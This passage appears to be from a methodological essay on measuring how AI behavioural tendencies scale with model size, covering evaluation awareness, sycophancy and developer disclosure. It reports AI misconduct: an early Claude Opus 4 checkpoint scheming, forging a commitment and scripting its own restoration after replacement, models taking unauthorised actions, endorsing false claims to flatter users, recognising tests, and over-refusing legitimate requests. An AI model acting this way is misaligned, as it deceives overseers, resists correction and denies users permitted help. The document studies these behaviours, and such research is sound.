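A single pair of model sizes gives no error estimate, but repeating the comparison across several families does. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies how alignment training leads models to silently override the task they were given. It reports that the gap on safety topics widens with size faster than the gap on capability topics in four of five families. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, for example, the safety gap grows from 12.7 to 44.3 percentage points and the capability gap from 12.5 to 29.9. If the gap in each family were equally likely to widen faster on either set of topics, at least four of the five families would show the reported pattern 19% of the time,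 so the evidence is suggestive but weak.

### Why more prompts barely help

The scatter s has two sources. One is sampling error, because each model answers a limited number of prompts. The other is real variation between models that size does not explain, such as the effect of the random seed or an undocumented change in training. If each model answers n prompts and shows the behaviour at rate p, then approximately

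s² = τ² + 1 / (n·p·(1 − p))

where τ is the standard deviation of the real variation. More prompts shrink only the last term. If τ is 0.5 logits and the rate is 10%, s is 0.52 with 500 prompts per model and 0.50 with 5,000. Ten times as many prompts would narrow the Qwen3 interval from ±1.03 to ±0.99.

Ordinary logistic regression on the individual answers hides this problem because it assumes that the line explains every real difference between models. In the same example, it would give an interval of about ±0.21 with 500 prompts per model and ±0.07 with 5,000. It is safer to calculate one log-odds value per model and fit the line to those values. Adding a random effect for each model serves the same purpose, because it allows models to fall above or below the line.

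More models narrow the interval, especially models at the ends of the size range, which add the most to Σ(x − x̄)². Extra seeds also help, but they average out only the part of τ that comes from the seed.

### What the test-recognition studies measured

All three studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each prompt gets a score for how much the model treats it as a test. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from real use, with ties counting as half. As in EvalDetectBench, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a question raises every prompt's score by the same amount. Li and colleagues chose it for this reason.

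Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek scored prompts with a linear probe on the model's internal activity. They averaged the activity on about 200 synthetic prompts labelled as tests and subtracted the average for matching prompts labelled as deployment, which gave a direction at each layer. A new prompt's score is how far its activity lies along that direction. Both studies tested their probes on 400 questions from the same dataset and kept each model's best layer. Nayan and colleagues instead got their main result by asking models whether each of 500 conversations was a test.

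### The reported power law

Chaudhary and colleagues give their sample as 15 models from four families, but the models they list for those families come to ten:

| Family | Sizes | Share of the information about a common slope |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27B, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 14% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8B, 14B | 5% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | None |

The last column assumes that each family has its own starting level but all share one slope. A family's contribution is then its own Σ(x − x̄)², so a family with a single model contributes nothing. Most of the evidence that the ability grows within families must come from Gemma 3, and the largest Gemma 3 model is an outlier from that family's trend.

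Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 but left it out of the main analysis. Its small models scored unusually high, and its scores did not rise with size. The researchers suspected that benchmark questions had contaminated Qwen's training data. *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, a version of the work posted on a forum, still describes a plan to study the Qwen and Llama families. Removing a family partly because its results differ from the others' makes the trend look more regular than it is.

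Manek pointed out that the earlier evidence of contamination came from mathematics benchmarks, and checked the test-recognition questions directly. Qwen models were no better than Gemma or Llama models at reproducing the rest of a question from its first 60%. The questions were also no more predictable to any of the models than similar ones from the same dataset. These checks cannot rule out broader exposure to text about AI testing, but they weaken the case for leaving Qwen out.

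The curve in the figure is also a problem. Evidence for a power law would include an estimate of the exponent and its uncertainty, but the figure's legend describes a square-root fit, y = a√x + b, which fixes the exponent at 0.5 and adds a constant. Because y is the distance of AUROC from 0.5, it cannot exceed 0.5. A curve that passed through 0.20 at one billion parameters and 0.35 at 70 billion would reach that limit at about 250 billion parameters and give impossible values for anything larger.

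A square-root axis also spreads out the large models and bunches up the small ones. Among the ten listed models, the 70B Llama alone accounts for just over half of Σ(x − x̄)², so the fitted curve depends heavily on that one model and is a poor basis for forecasting larger models.

### When each family needs its own slope

With several families, a researcher can choose among three models:

- **One line for everything,** y = a + b·x. This treats differences between families as if they were effects of size.
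- **Separate levels and one slope,** y = a_f + b·x, where f is the family. This is the minimum for any study that pools families.
- **Separate levels and slopes,** y = a_f + b_f·x. This lets the effect of size differ between families.

Claiming that a trend holds across families requires fitting a separate slope for each family, since a single slope assumes that they all share the same trend. Estimating the error of each slope takes at least three sizes per family, and a useful estimate takes five or more.

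Manek's published scores cover 11 models and give the following slopes, in AUROC per tenfold increase in size:

| Family | Sizes | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | −0.01 | ±0.09 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | −0.15 | ±0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | −0.38 | Cannot be estimated |
| All, separate levels and one slope | 11 models | −0.05 | ±0.09 |

The Gemma 2 interval is misleadingly narrow because its three scores (0.756, 0.660 and 0.586) fall almost exactly on a line, which three points can easily do by luck. Their scatter around the line is 0.002, compared with 0.047 for Qwen2.5. Estimating a single scatter from both families widens the Gemma 2 interval to ±0.13.

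The standard error of the difference between two independent slopes is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The Gemma 2 slope is 0.14 lower than the Qwen2.5 slope, with an interval of ±0.15 when calculated from the shared scatter. The families may well differ, but the interval just includes zero, so these nine models are not quite enough to establish it.

Manek also describes the Qwen2.5 trend as non-monotonic, because AUROC rises to 0.792 at 3B, drops to 0.690 at 7B and recovers to 0.754 at 14B. A flat trend with ordinary scatter between models would look much the same. Sampling error explains only part of that scatter. With 400 questions, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so testing on unlimited similar questions would reduce the scatter only from 0.047 to about 0.040. We would need repeated training runs to tell whether 7B is unusual, and Qwen has not released any.

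Manek's data seem to show no general increase. The shared slope in these families is unlikely to be above about +0.04. This doesn't directly refute Chaudhary and colleagues, because the only family both studies tested is Qwen2.5, and neither found a rise there.

In Nayan and colleagues' results for instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, probe AUROC rises from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B, which agrees with the upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported. In the matching base models, it is 0.761, 0.773 and 0.696. The rise in the instruction-tuned models may therefore come from how post-training affects each size, but this is uncertain with only three sizes in each group.

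### Size compared with instruction tuning

When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly, AUROC rose by about 0.07 per tenfold increase in model size. Models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, while humans had scored 0.819 in earlier work. Instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family.

To compare the two effects, convert the tuning effect into an equivalent change in size. If AUROC rises by b per tenfold increase, a gain of δ is equivalent to multiplying the number of parameters by

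10^(δ / b)

With b = 0.07, a gain of 0.05 matches the expected effect of about a 5-fold increase in size, and a gain of 0.17 matches that of about a 270-fold increase. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the tested models cover only a 64-fold range, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It is also very sensitive to the slope. The same gain would match a 50-fold increase if b were 0.10, and about a 2,500-fold increase if b were 0.05. A safer claim is that the largest tuning effect exceeded the expected effect of the study's entire size range, which is about 0.13.

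The 37 models are also not independent observations. Nayan and colleagues count each Qwen3 checkpoint twice, once with written-out reasoning and once without, and many of the other entries are base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. An interval for the slope should account for both kinds of overlap.

Part of the tuning effect probably reflects a better ability to answer questions. In Gemma 2 9B, instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.17 when researchers asked the model directly, but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.755 to 0.707. Across all the models, the two measures had a correlation of −0.11, which was not statistically significant. They can also give different slopes within a single family. Manek also asked the Qwen2.5 models directly, and their accuracy rose by 0.05 (±0.10) per tenfold increase in size while their probe scores stayed flat.

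The cues that models use can also change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, sorted the reasons six models gave for calling a prompt a test. Below five billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion, this share fell to about 60%, and the share that involved recalling a known benchmark or reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. A rising score could therefore combine two abilities that grow at different rates, although the stated reasons may not be what determined the models' answers.

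Formatting can produce much of a probe's score for evaluation awareness. Devbunova (2026) found in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that standard probes largely track the format of benchmark questions. With Devbunova's prompts, which separate format from purpose, Nayan and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.622 for the best model. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary conversations to 0.508, close to chance. Researchers who want to know whether larger models understand that they are being tested should fit the trend to scores from prompts like these.

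Small choices in method can also matter as much as model size. Li and colleagues found that using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with choosing the best questions for each. That is slightly more than the effect Nayan and colleagues found for a tenfold increase in size.

Up to about 32 billion parameters, larger models probably do somewhat better when asked whether a conversation is a test. The evidence does not support a general law relating model size to the internal signal. Both measures are closer to capability than to propensity. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal signal in OLMo 3 barely predicts whether the model will voice suspicion.

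### Pooling many families through a shared measure of capability

The main alternative to building a ladder is to use the hundreds of models that already exist. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) treats the three to five sizes of a typical open family as too few for reliable predictions, and replaces size with a measure of capability that all families share.

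They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models, reduced these to three numbers per model. The three together explain about 97% of the variation. Call them S. For a model m from family f, trained with compute C, the method assumes

S_m = θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f

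log-odds of the outcome = β · S_m + α

Each family has its own θ and ν, so some families gain more capability than others from the same compute. All families share β and α, so two models with the same capability scores should have the same outcome, whoever trained them. This assumption allows fitting a single curve to data from every family.

This method works well for capabilities. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the performance of 30 stronger ones. On a word-unscrambling task, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.004, compared with 0.013 when they used training compute instead. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks from weaker models, and published predictions for models that did not yet exist. Because the method needs only benchmark scores, it also works for closed models whose size is secret.

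For a propensity, post-training threatens the assumption that capability determines the outcome. Developers can train two equally capable models to refuse at very different rates. The second equation then needs another term:

log-odds of the behaviour = β · S_m + α + c · P_m

Here P is the difference in post-training, as in the confounding formula, and standard benchmarks provide little information about it. If developers of more capable models also train harder against a behaviour, the effect of that training will look like an effect of capability in a fit without P. PropensityBench's results suggest that the missing term can be large, since a straight-line fit on general capability would explain only about 1% of the variation in its scores.

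Ruan and colleagues used base models for their main analysis "to avoid the complexities introduced by instruction tuning". They found similar results with instruction-tuned models, but they measured only capabilities. They also name differences between models in the same family as a limitation. Qwen3 is a clear example, because its training method changes at 32B.

Adding models doesn't solve this, because models from one developer tend to deviate from the curve in similar ways. If half of the unexplained variance were shared within each family, 77 models in 21 equal families would give about as much information about an average as 33 independent models. A better test is to leave out all the models from one developer, fit the curve to the rest, and use it to predict the ones left out. If the predictions fail, capability alone is not enough to predict how a model will behave.

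Observational scaling laws are therefore better suited to studying whether models can recognise a test when asked than whether they behave differently during one. For propensities, they are most useful as a control. A researcher with a matched ladder can plot the behaviour against both size and measured capability to see whether larger models behave differently mainly because they understand the task better.

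### Questions to put to a published trend

1. **How many sizes does each family have?** Count distinct checkpoints, and ignore families with one size when judging a slope within families. Two sizes give a direction but no error, and three give an error estimate that is itself unreliable.
2. **Does the interval reflect scatter between models?** An interval that becomes very narrow when the researchers add prompts probably does not. If the study gives only a correlation or a p-value, plot the individual scores and calculate the slope.
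3. **What else changed with size?** Check the training method, teacher model, chat template and means of access. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS-20B, and its score varied substantially between them.
4. **Who decided which models to leave out, and when?** A reason fixed before testing is much stronger than one found after a family failed to fit. The study should show the trend with the excluded models put back in.
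5. **Does one model determine the result?** Refit the line without the largest model, then without the smallest. If the sign changes, there is no established trend.
6. **Did the researchers estimate the shape of the curve or assume it?** A named law should come with a fitted exponent, an interval and a comparison with a flat line. Its predictions should also stay within the possible range of the measure.
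7. **Does the score mean the same thing at every size?** Look for the share of usable answers and for controls on format and knowledge. In Manek's direct test, Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer only 60% of the time, so its accuracy describes a selected part of the questions.
8. **How many trends did the study test?** Out of 20 flat trends, about one will look significant at the 5% level. Canale handles this well by registering the analysis in advance and giving both ordinary and simultaneous intervals, which are wider to allow for several tests. The compute needed to correct risky dispositions grew as N^0.48, with a simultaneous interval of 0.30 to 0.65 for the exponent. For removing a planted behaviour with a known trigger, the exponent was 1.01, but its interval ran from −0.15 to 2.17. Without the intervals, the second trend would look twice as strong as the first, although the data cannot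 even exclude a flat line.
9. **Has the trend predicted a model that was not used to fit it?** *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits its curves to a family's smaller models and records a prediction for each larger one before measuring it. A propensity study can do the same at no extra cost by setting aside its largest model until the end. The prediction should include an interval for a single new model, which is wider than the interval for the line because the new model will have scatter of its own.

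## What frontier developers withhold and what their own ladders showed

A large developer already has what it needs to build a post-trained size ladder: base models at several sizes, its own post-training data and enough compute to repeat runs. Anthropic and Google published propensity results from such ladders in 2022 and 2023, but neither company released the models.

### Ladders inside Anthropic and Google

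In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic's internal models of up to 52 billion parameters, varying both model size and the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) summarise the findings on flattery in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*: larger models repeated users' opinions more often, and RLHF did not reduce the habit and sometimes increased it. Held and colleagues later reused some of the 2022 questions for base models.

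Varying both is the right design, but outsiders could reuse only the questions. They could not give the models a different test, check that training matched across sizes, or find out whether a second set of runs would show the same trend.

Wei and colleagues repeated three of the flattery tests on Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In each test, a user states an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks for the model's view on a question with no correct answer. The score is the share of 1,000 questions on which the model picks the answer that matches the user's opinion. When the researchers removed the user's opinion, the models showed no preference for those answers.

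Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised the score by 19.8% on average, and going from 62 to 540 billion raised it by another 10.0%. If these are percentage points, the gain per tenfold increase in size fell from about 22 points to about 11. Instruction tuning, which here means SFT on tasks phrased as instructions, raised the smallest model's score by 26.0%, nearly as much as the whole 68-fold increase in size.

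Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may simply be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. The base-model study of risk questions has the same problem. Researchers could test the idea by asking the models which option the user would choose, but Google never released PaLM's weights.

A second test, using 2,500 false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, partly answers the objection. When the user gave no opinion, every instruction-tuned model except the smallest rejected nearly all of the sums. When the user agreed with a sum, the models tended to agree too, so the larger ones were endorsing claims they could identify as false.

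Wei and colleagues then trained the models to ignore users' opinions when judging a claim. They included a second 62-billion-parameter model with longer pretraining. The smallest fall in flattery (4.7%) and the largest (10.0%) both occurred at 62 billion parameters, so something other than size strongly influenced how much the training reduced flattery. The training data also differed between models, because the researchers removed from each model's data the claims that model had judged wrongly.

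This training took 20 minutes on 64 of Google's TPUv4 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. The four runs used about 3,300 chip-hours in total. For a company that already has the base models, compute is not a serious obstacle to building a ladder like this.

Commercial assistants may not follow the trend seen in a research ladder. In preliminary tests, Wei and colleagues found no significant flattery in ChatGPT or Google's Bard. They suggest that extra fine-tuning or instructions added to the prompt may explain the difference.

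### What developers disclose about current models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall partly reflects stricter scoring, according to the project's summary page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some companies also disclosed less, including AI21 Labs, which published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

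The most relevant indicators cover a model's size, its architecture and any model it derives from, such as a teacher used for distillation. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on these indicators. Even a perfect score would not provide enough information for a size study, because the Index scores each company's flagship model and has no indicator for whether the smaller models were trained the same way.

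The developers' own reports fill few of the gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages but covers post-training in one sentence. It describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of several sources. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful change in the training section for the next version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's training in two short paragraphs.

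Google has been similarly brief about Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes the pretraining data as "a large-scale, diverse collection". In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company promises more essential information than in earlier cards.

For a study of propensity and size, these are the main omissions:

| Item | What developers publish | What outsiders cannot do without it |
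|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | None for Claude Mythos 5 or the GPT-6 models | Place a model on the size axis |
| Base model | None for the Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini flagships | Measure what post-training changed, or give every size the same post-training |
| Intermediate checkpoints | None. Anthropic keeps snapshots from training, and OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints | Find out when a behaviour appeared |
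| Post-training data | Broad categories | Check whether any examples targeted the behaviour |
| Reward design | The behaviour they want, but not the full reward | Check whether training rewarded or penalised the behaviour |

*Behold Mythos!*, an article on the Claude 5 release, also lists the architecture and training methods as undisclosed. The choices in the last two rows of the table matter because developers say they change behaviour. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to improvements ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning.

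The EU's AI Act has produced some further disclosure by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any. Google has since published its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the open Gemma 4 family in a single document, and OpenAI has published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

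OpenAI's summary lists the amount of training text as more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest of three ranges on the form. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, would fall in the same range. The summary names three earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as sources of synthetic data for Astra's training. It doesn't give the number of synthetic examples or the training stage that used them, and a researcher would need both to judge how far Astra's tendencies came from those models.

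### Three GPT-6 models without sizes

OpenAI comes close to publishing results from a current ladder. Alongside Astra, it sells GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative, and GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and most cost-efficient model. The system card gives results for all three, including from tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and from a test in which the model can find a message board used by other agents.

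| Result | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted jailbreaks on high-risk biology | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Resisted jailbreaks on cyberattacks | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Tried to contact other agents, having found the board | 27% | 26% | 0% |
| Took a specified unauthorised action, having found the board | 0% | 11% | 0% |

If price reflects size, resistance to the biology jailbreaks rises with size, while unauthorised action peaks in the middle of the size range. But OpenAI gives no parameter counts, and its statement that Sol and Luna used "the same types of data and training" doesn't specify the amounts, the settings or whether Astra served as a teacher. The models also differ in capability, with Luna finding the message board in 76% of attempts, compared with at least 96% for the others. OpenAI also notes that some of Luna's jailbreak scores may come from a general tendency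 to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

Such trends can change between model generations. While working on hard hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit a planted bait target in 59.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%, a gap of about 1.8 logits. None of the three GPT-6 models tried it, so a slope fitted to the older pair would have wrongly predicted a difference among the newer models.

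### Open weights with parts missing

Downloadable models make up for only some of what frontier developers withhold. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 on the Transparency Index despite releasing weights.

Some releases also lack a base model. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, only as finished assistants, and Qwen3-32B has no public base model either. Even a single developer may publish base versions of some models but not others. DeepSeek published the base model for V3.1, and Moonshot published one for the original Kimi K2, but they may not have done so for later releases.

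Developers may also withhold the largest model in a family, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025 and Meta did with Behemoth. A ladder built from the released models then lacks its most informative point. In September 2026, the four highest-ranked models in Mozilla's comparison were closed and the next four were open.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic allowed Apollo Research to publish a comparison that shows the value of a single withheld checkpoint. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* tests an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and the released version on the same seven tasks, in which a model can pursue a goal by deceiving its developers or users. In its most extreme transcript, the early checkpoint forged a legal commitment and wrote scripts meant to restore its preferred settings after it was replaced.

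Apollo Research ran the tasks with two kinds of prompt. When the prompt told the model to pursue its goal above all else, the early and released checkpoints schemed at rates that did not differ significantly. When the prompt gave a goal without this urging, or in one task no goal at all, the released checkpoint schemed about half as often as the early one, and the 95% intervals did not overlap.

If the early rate was p, halving it lowers the log-odds by

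ln[ (2 − p) / (1 − p) ]

which is at least ln 2, or 0.69 logits. Both checkpoints belong to the same model, so they presumably have the same number of parameters, and the change must come from training.

The released Opus 4 still schemed more in this setting than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Opus costs more than Sonnet and is probably larger, so it's tempting to read the gap as an effect of size. With the equation used throughout for size and training, the gap in log-odds is

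gap = b · log₁₀(N_Opus / N_Sonnet) + c · (P_Opus − P_Sonnet)

Outsiders don't know the ratio of Opus's size to Sonnet's or how their training differs. Even if the sizes leaked, one measured gap could not separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Suppose Opus is five times larger, size has no effect, and the two models' training differs as much as the two Opus checkpoints' training does. The comparison would then show a false slope of about 1 logit per tenfold increase in size. Testing more Sonnet models would not solve this, because each release has its own training.

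A newer comparison has the same problem. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes Fable 5's higher price to its size, so the Mythos models are probably larger than Opus. Opus 5, the best-behaved of the four, would then be a middle-sized model. Its better behaviour could be due to its size, better training or both.

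Apollo Research warns that its tests mix capability with propensity, and it considers only the task without a goal a clean measure of propensity. It had advised against deploying the early checkpoint and remains unsure whether that advice was too cautious. Because it did not know how Anthropic had trained that checkpoint, it could report that scheming had fallen but not which change had reduced it. Knowing which change was responsible would have been more useful to other developers.

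### Reasons for withholding

Competition is the most general reason for withholding details. Blankvoort and colleagues write that developers were more open about training data until competition made secrecy an advantage and a way to avoid liability. A rival that learns the details of a reward or a data mixture can skip months of experiments. According to thezvi, Anthropic also restricts how competitors can use the finished product, by blocking some of Fable 5's help with training frontier models.

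Researchers reply that secrecy is avoidable, since some companies disclose far more than others. IBM scored 95 on the Transparency Index while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritises transparency. This reply is only partly convincing, because IBM is not competing to build the most capable model. Blankvoort and colleagues' assessment is a better answer to the claim that disclosure is a burden. It gave the small team behind Apertus top marks for meeting the EU's requirements, so a much richer company could meet them too.

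Developers have a reason to hide written reasoning and token probabilities as well as weights, because a competitor could train a model on them, a practice called distillation. A competitor could not do this with published figures on how often a model deceives people. Hiding reasoning also hampers safety research. Apollo Research could not properly check whether OpenAI's o-series models recognised its tests, because OpenAI did not publish their full reasoning.

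Misuse is the strongest argument against releasing weights, since base models do not refuse harmful requests and an assistant's refusals are easy to remove. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning it can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer could not recall such a model after releasing its weights.

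This argument is much weaker for small models, which are less capable than many already available to download, and it does not apply to facts such as the number of sizes a developer tested. A developer could release the smaller models in a ladder without adding much to the risk of misuse. The release would still reveal something about its training to competitors, though a ladder from an older generation would reveal less.

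### What partial access would let outsiders conclude

**Access for vetted researchers** already exists, mostly for purposes other than measuring trends across model sizes. OpenAI's trusted-access programmes let approved biologists and security specialists use finished models with fewer refusals, which doesn't help measure a size trend. Anthropic's outside evaluators get closer to what is needed, because they can test versions with and without harmlessness training. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, and thezvi reports that this version was stronger at AI research than the released one.

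An outsider with several checkpoints of one model can conclude that training changed a behaviour. To draw a conclusion about size, they also need models of several sizes and a record of how each one's training differed. In both cases, they need the freedom to publish. Apollo Research compared the two Opus checkpoints with Anthropic's permission. If developers allow only the comparisons that make them look good, the published evidence will mislead even when every result is accurate.

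A developer can run **evaluations on its own ladder** without sharing any models. Wei and colleagues' study is an example, and OpenAI's midtraining experiment shows that developers still train matched versions of a model to study behaviour. Readers who trust the report can conclude that the trend exists in those models, but they cannot rule out a confound that the developer omitted or did not notice. The result would be more credible if the developer committed to the tests in advance, trained at least two seeds per size and published the record sheet described earlier, with any confidential entries marked as such.

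**Publishing slopes without weights** would be useful even if parameter counts stayed secret. The slope depends only on the ratios between sizes, because

log₁₀(N / N₀) = log₁₀(N) − log₁₀(N₀)

and subtracting the same constant from every point does not change a line's slope. A developer could call its smallest model 1 and the others 4, 16 and 64, then publish the rate for each. Rounding these figures would do little harm. Overstating a hundredfold range by 20% lowers the slope by only about 4%.

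With the individual rates, readers could refit the line. The developer could also use its private ladder to predict the flagship's rate before release. Anyone with ordinary paid access could then check the prediction by testing the flagship under the same conditions as the smaller models.

The check's usefulness depends on how far models scatter around the fitted line. Suppose the line is fitted to five sizes, each four times larger than the last, and predicts a rate of 10% for a flagship four times larger again. If models typically lie 0.5 logits from the line, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 1% to 53%, so almost any result would count as a success. If they typically lie 0.2 logits from it, the interval runs from 4% to 22%. Carefully matching the models' training could reduce the scatter to that level.

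**Disclosure to regulators** could show whether a published slope reflects differences in training as well as model size. The EU's public summaries are too coarse for this, but the AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, including parameter counts, and the EU's AI Office can request this documentation. A regulator with access to the full training records could state whether every size had the same post-training, without revealing what it was. If every size did, readers who trusted the regulator could treat the slope as the effect of size under that developer's recipe.
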